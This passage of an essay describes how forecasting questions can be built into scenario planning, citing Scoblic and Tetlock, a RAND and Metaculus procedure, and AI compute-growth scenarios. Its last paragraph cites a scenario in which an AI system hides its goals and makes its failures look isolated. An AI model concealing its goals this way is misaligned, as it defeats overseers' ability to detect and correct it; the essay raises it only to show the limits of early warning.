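Scoblic and Tetlock also want the questions in a cluster to be diverse. In the example, a "yes" is seven times as likely if China is on the way to triumph as if it is not, so each independent "yes" multiplies the odds of triumph by seven. Three such answers would raise the odds from 1:3 to 343:3, or 99%. But if all three had the same cause, such as a brief economic boom, they would count as only one piece of evidence, and the chance of triumph would be 70%.

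In late 2020, a government could imagine the pandemic giving way to a quick return to normal or causing years of disruption. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) suggested that a government should plan for the long haul if forecasters doubted an effective vaccine could be distributed by spring. Forecasters at the time gave a 68% chance that a vaccine would be widely available by the end of March 2021. A government could therefore expect a quick return to normal, but it still needed a plan for longer disruption because there was a 32% chance of being wrong.

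Researchers at RAND and Metaculus have since turned the proposal into a procedure. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman, sets out five steps. First, the team agrees on the issue. Second, it writes scenarios and breaks them down into driving forces and observable signals. Third, it turns the most informative signals into forecasting questions. Fourth, it feeds the forecasts back into the scenarios, and reconsiders the scenarios when an answer is surprising. Finally, it briefs policymakers and starts again. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* similarly encourages intelligence analysts to build forecasts into methods they already use, including scenario planning.

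Forecasters could draw many such questions from the AI scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the computing power used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in its slowest stories and 3.5-fold in its fastest. Forecasters could estimate the probability that growth in 2027 will exceed threefold, which would suggest which group of stories is more likely. The Government Office for Science tells officials to ask how they would know which future they are moving towards, and such forecasts would be one way to find out.

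Questions about what happens after the transition are harder. Short-term questions help answer them only if the question writers know how early signs relate to the later world, and nobody can check that in time. Bets on METR's test results have the same problem. Sometimes there may be no early sign to ask about. In Take-Off, the AI system hides its goals, its failures look like isolated incidents, and its makers' repairs seem to work. Until the system acts, this future might look much the same as one with a safe system. Forecasters could see that AI was taking off but be unable to tell whether the system was safe.
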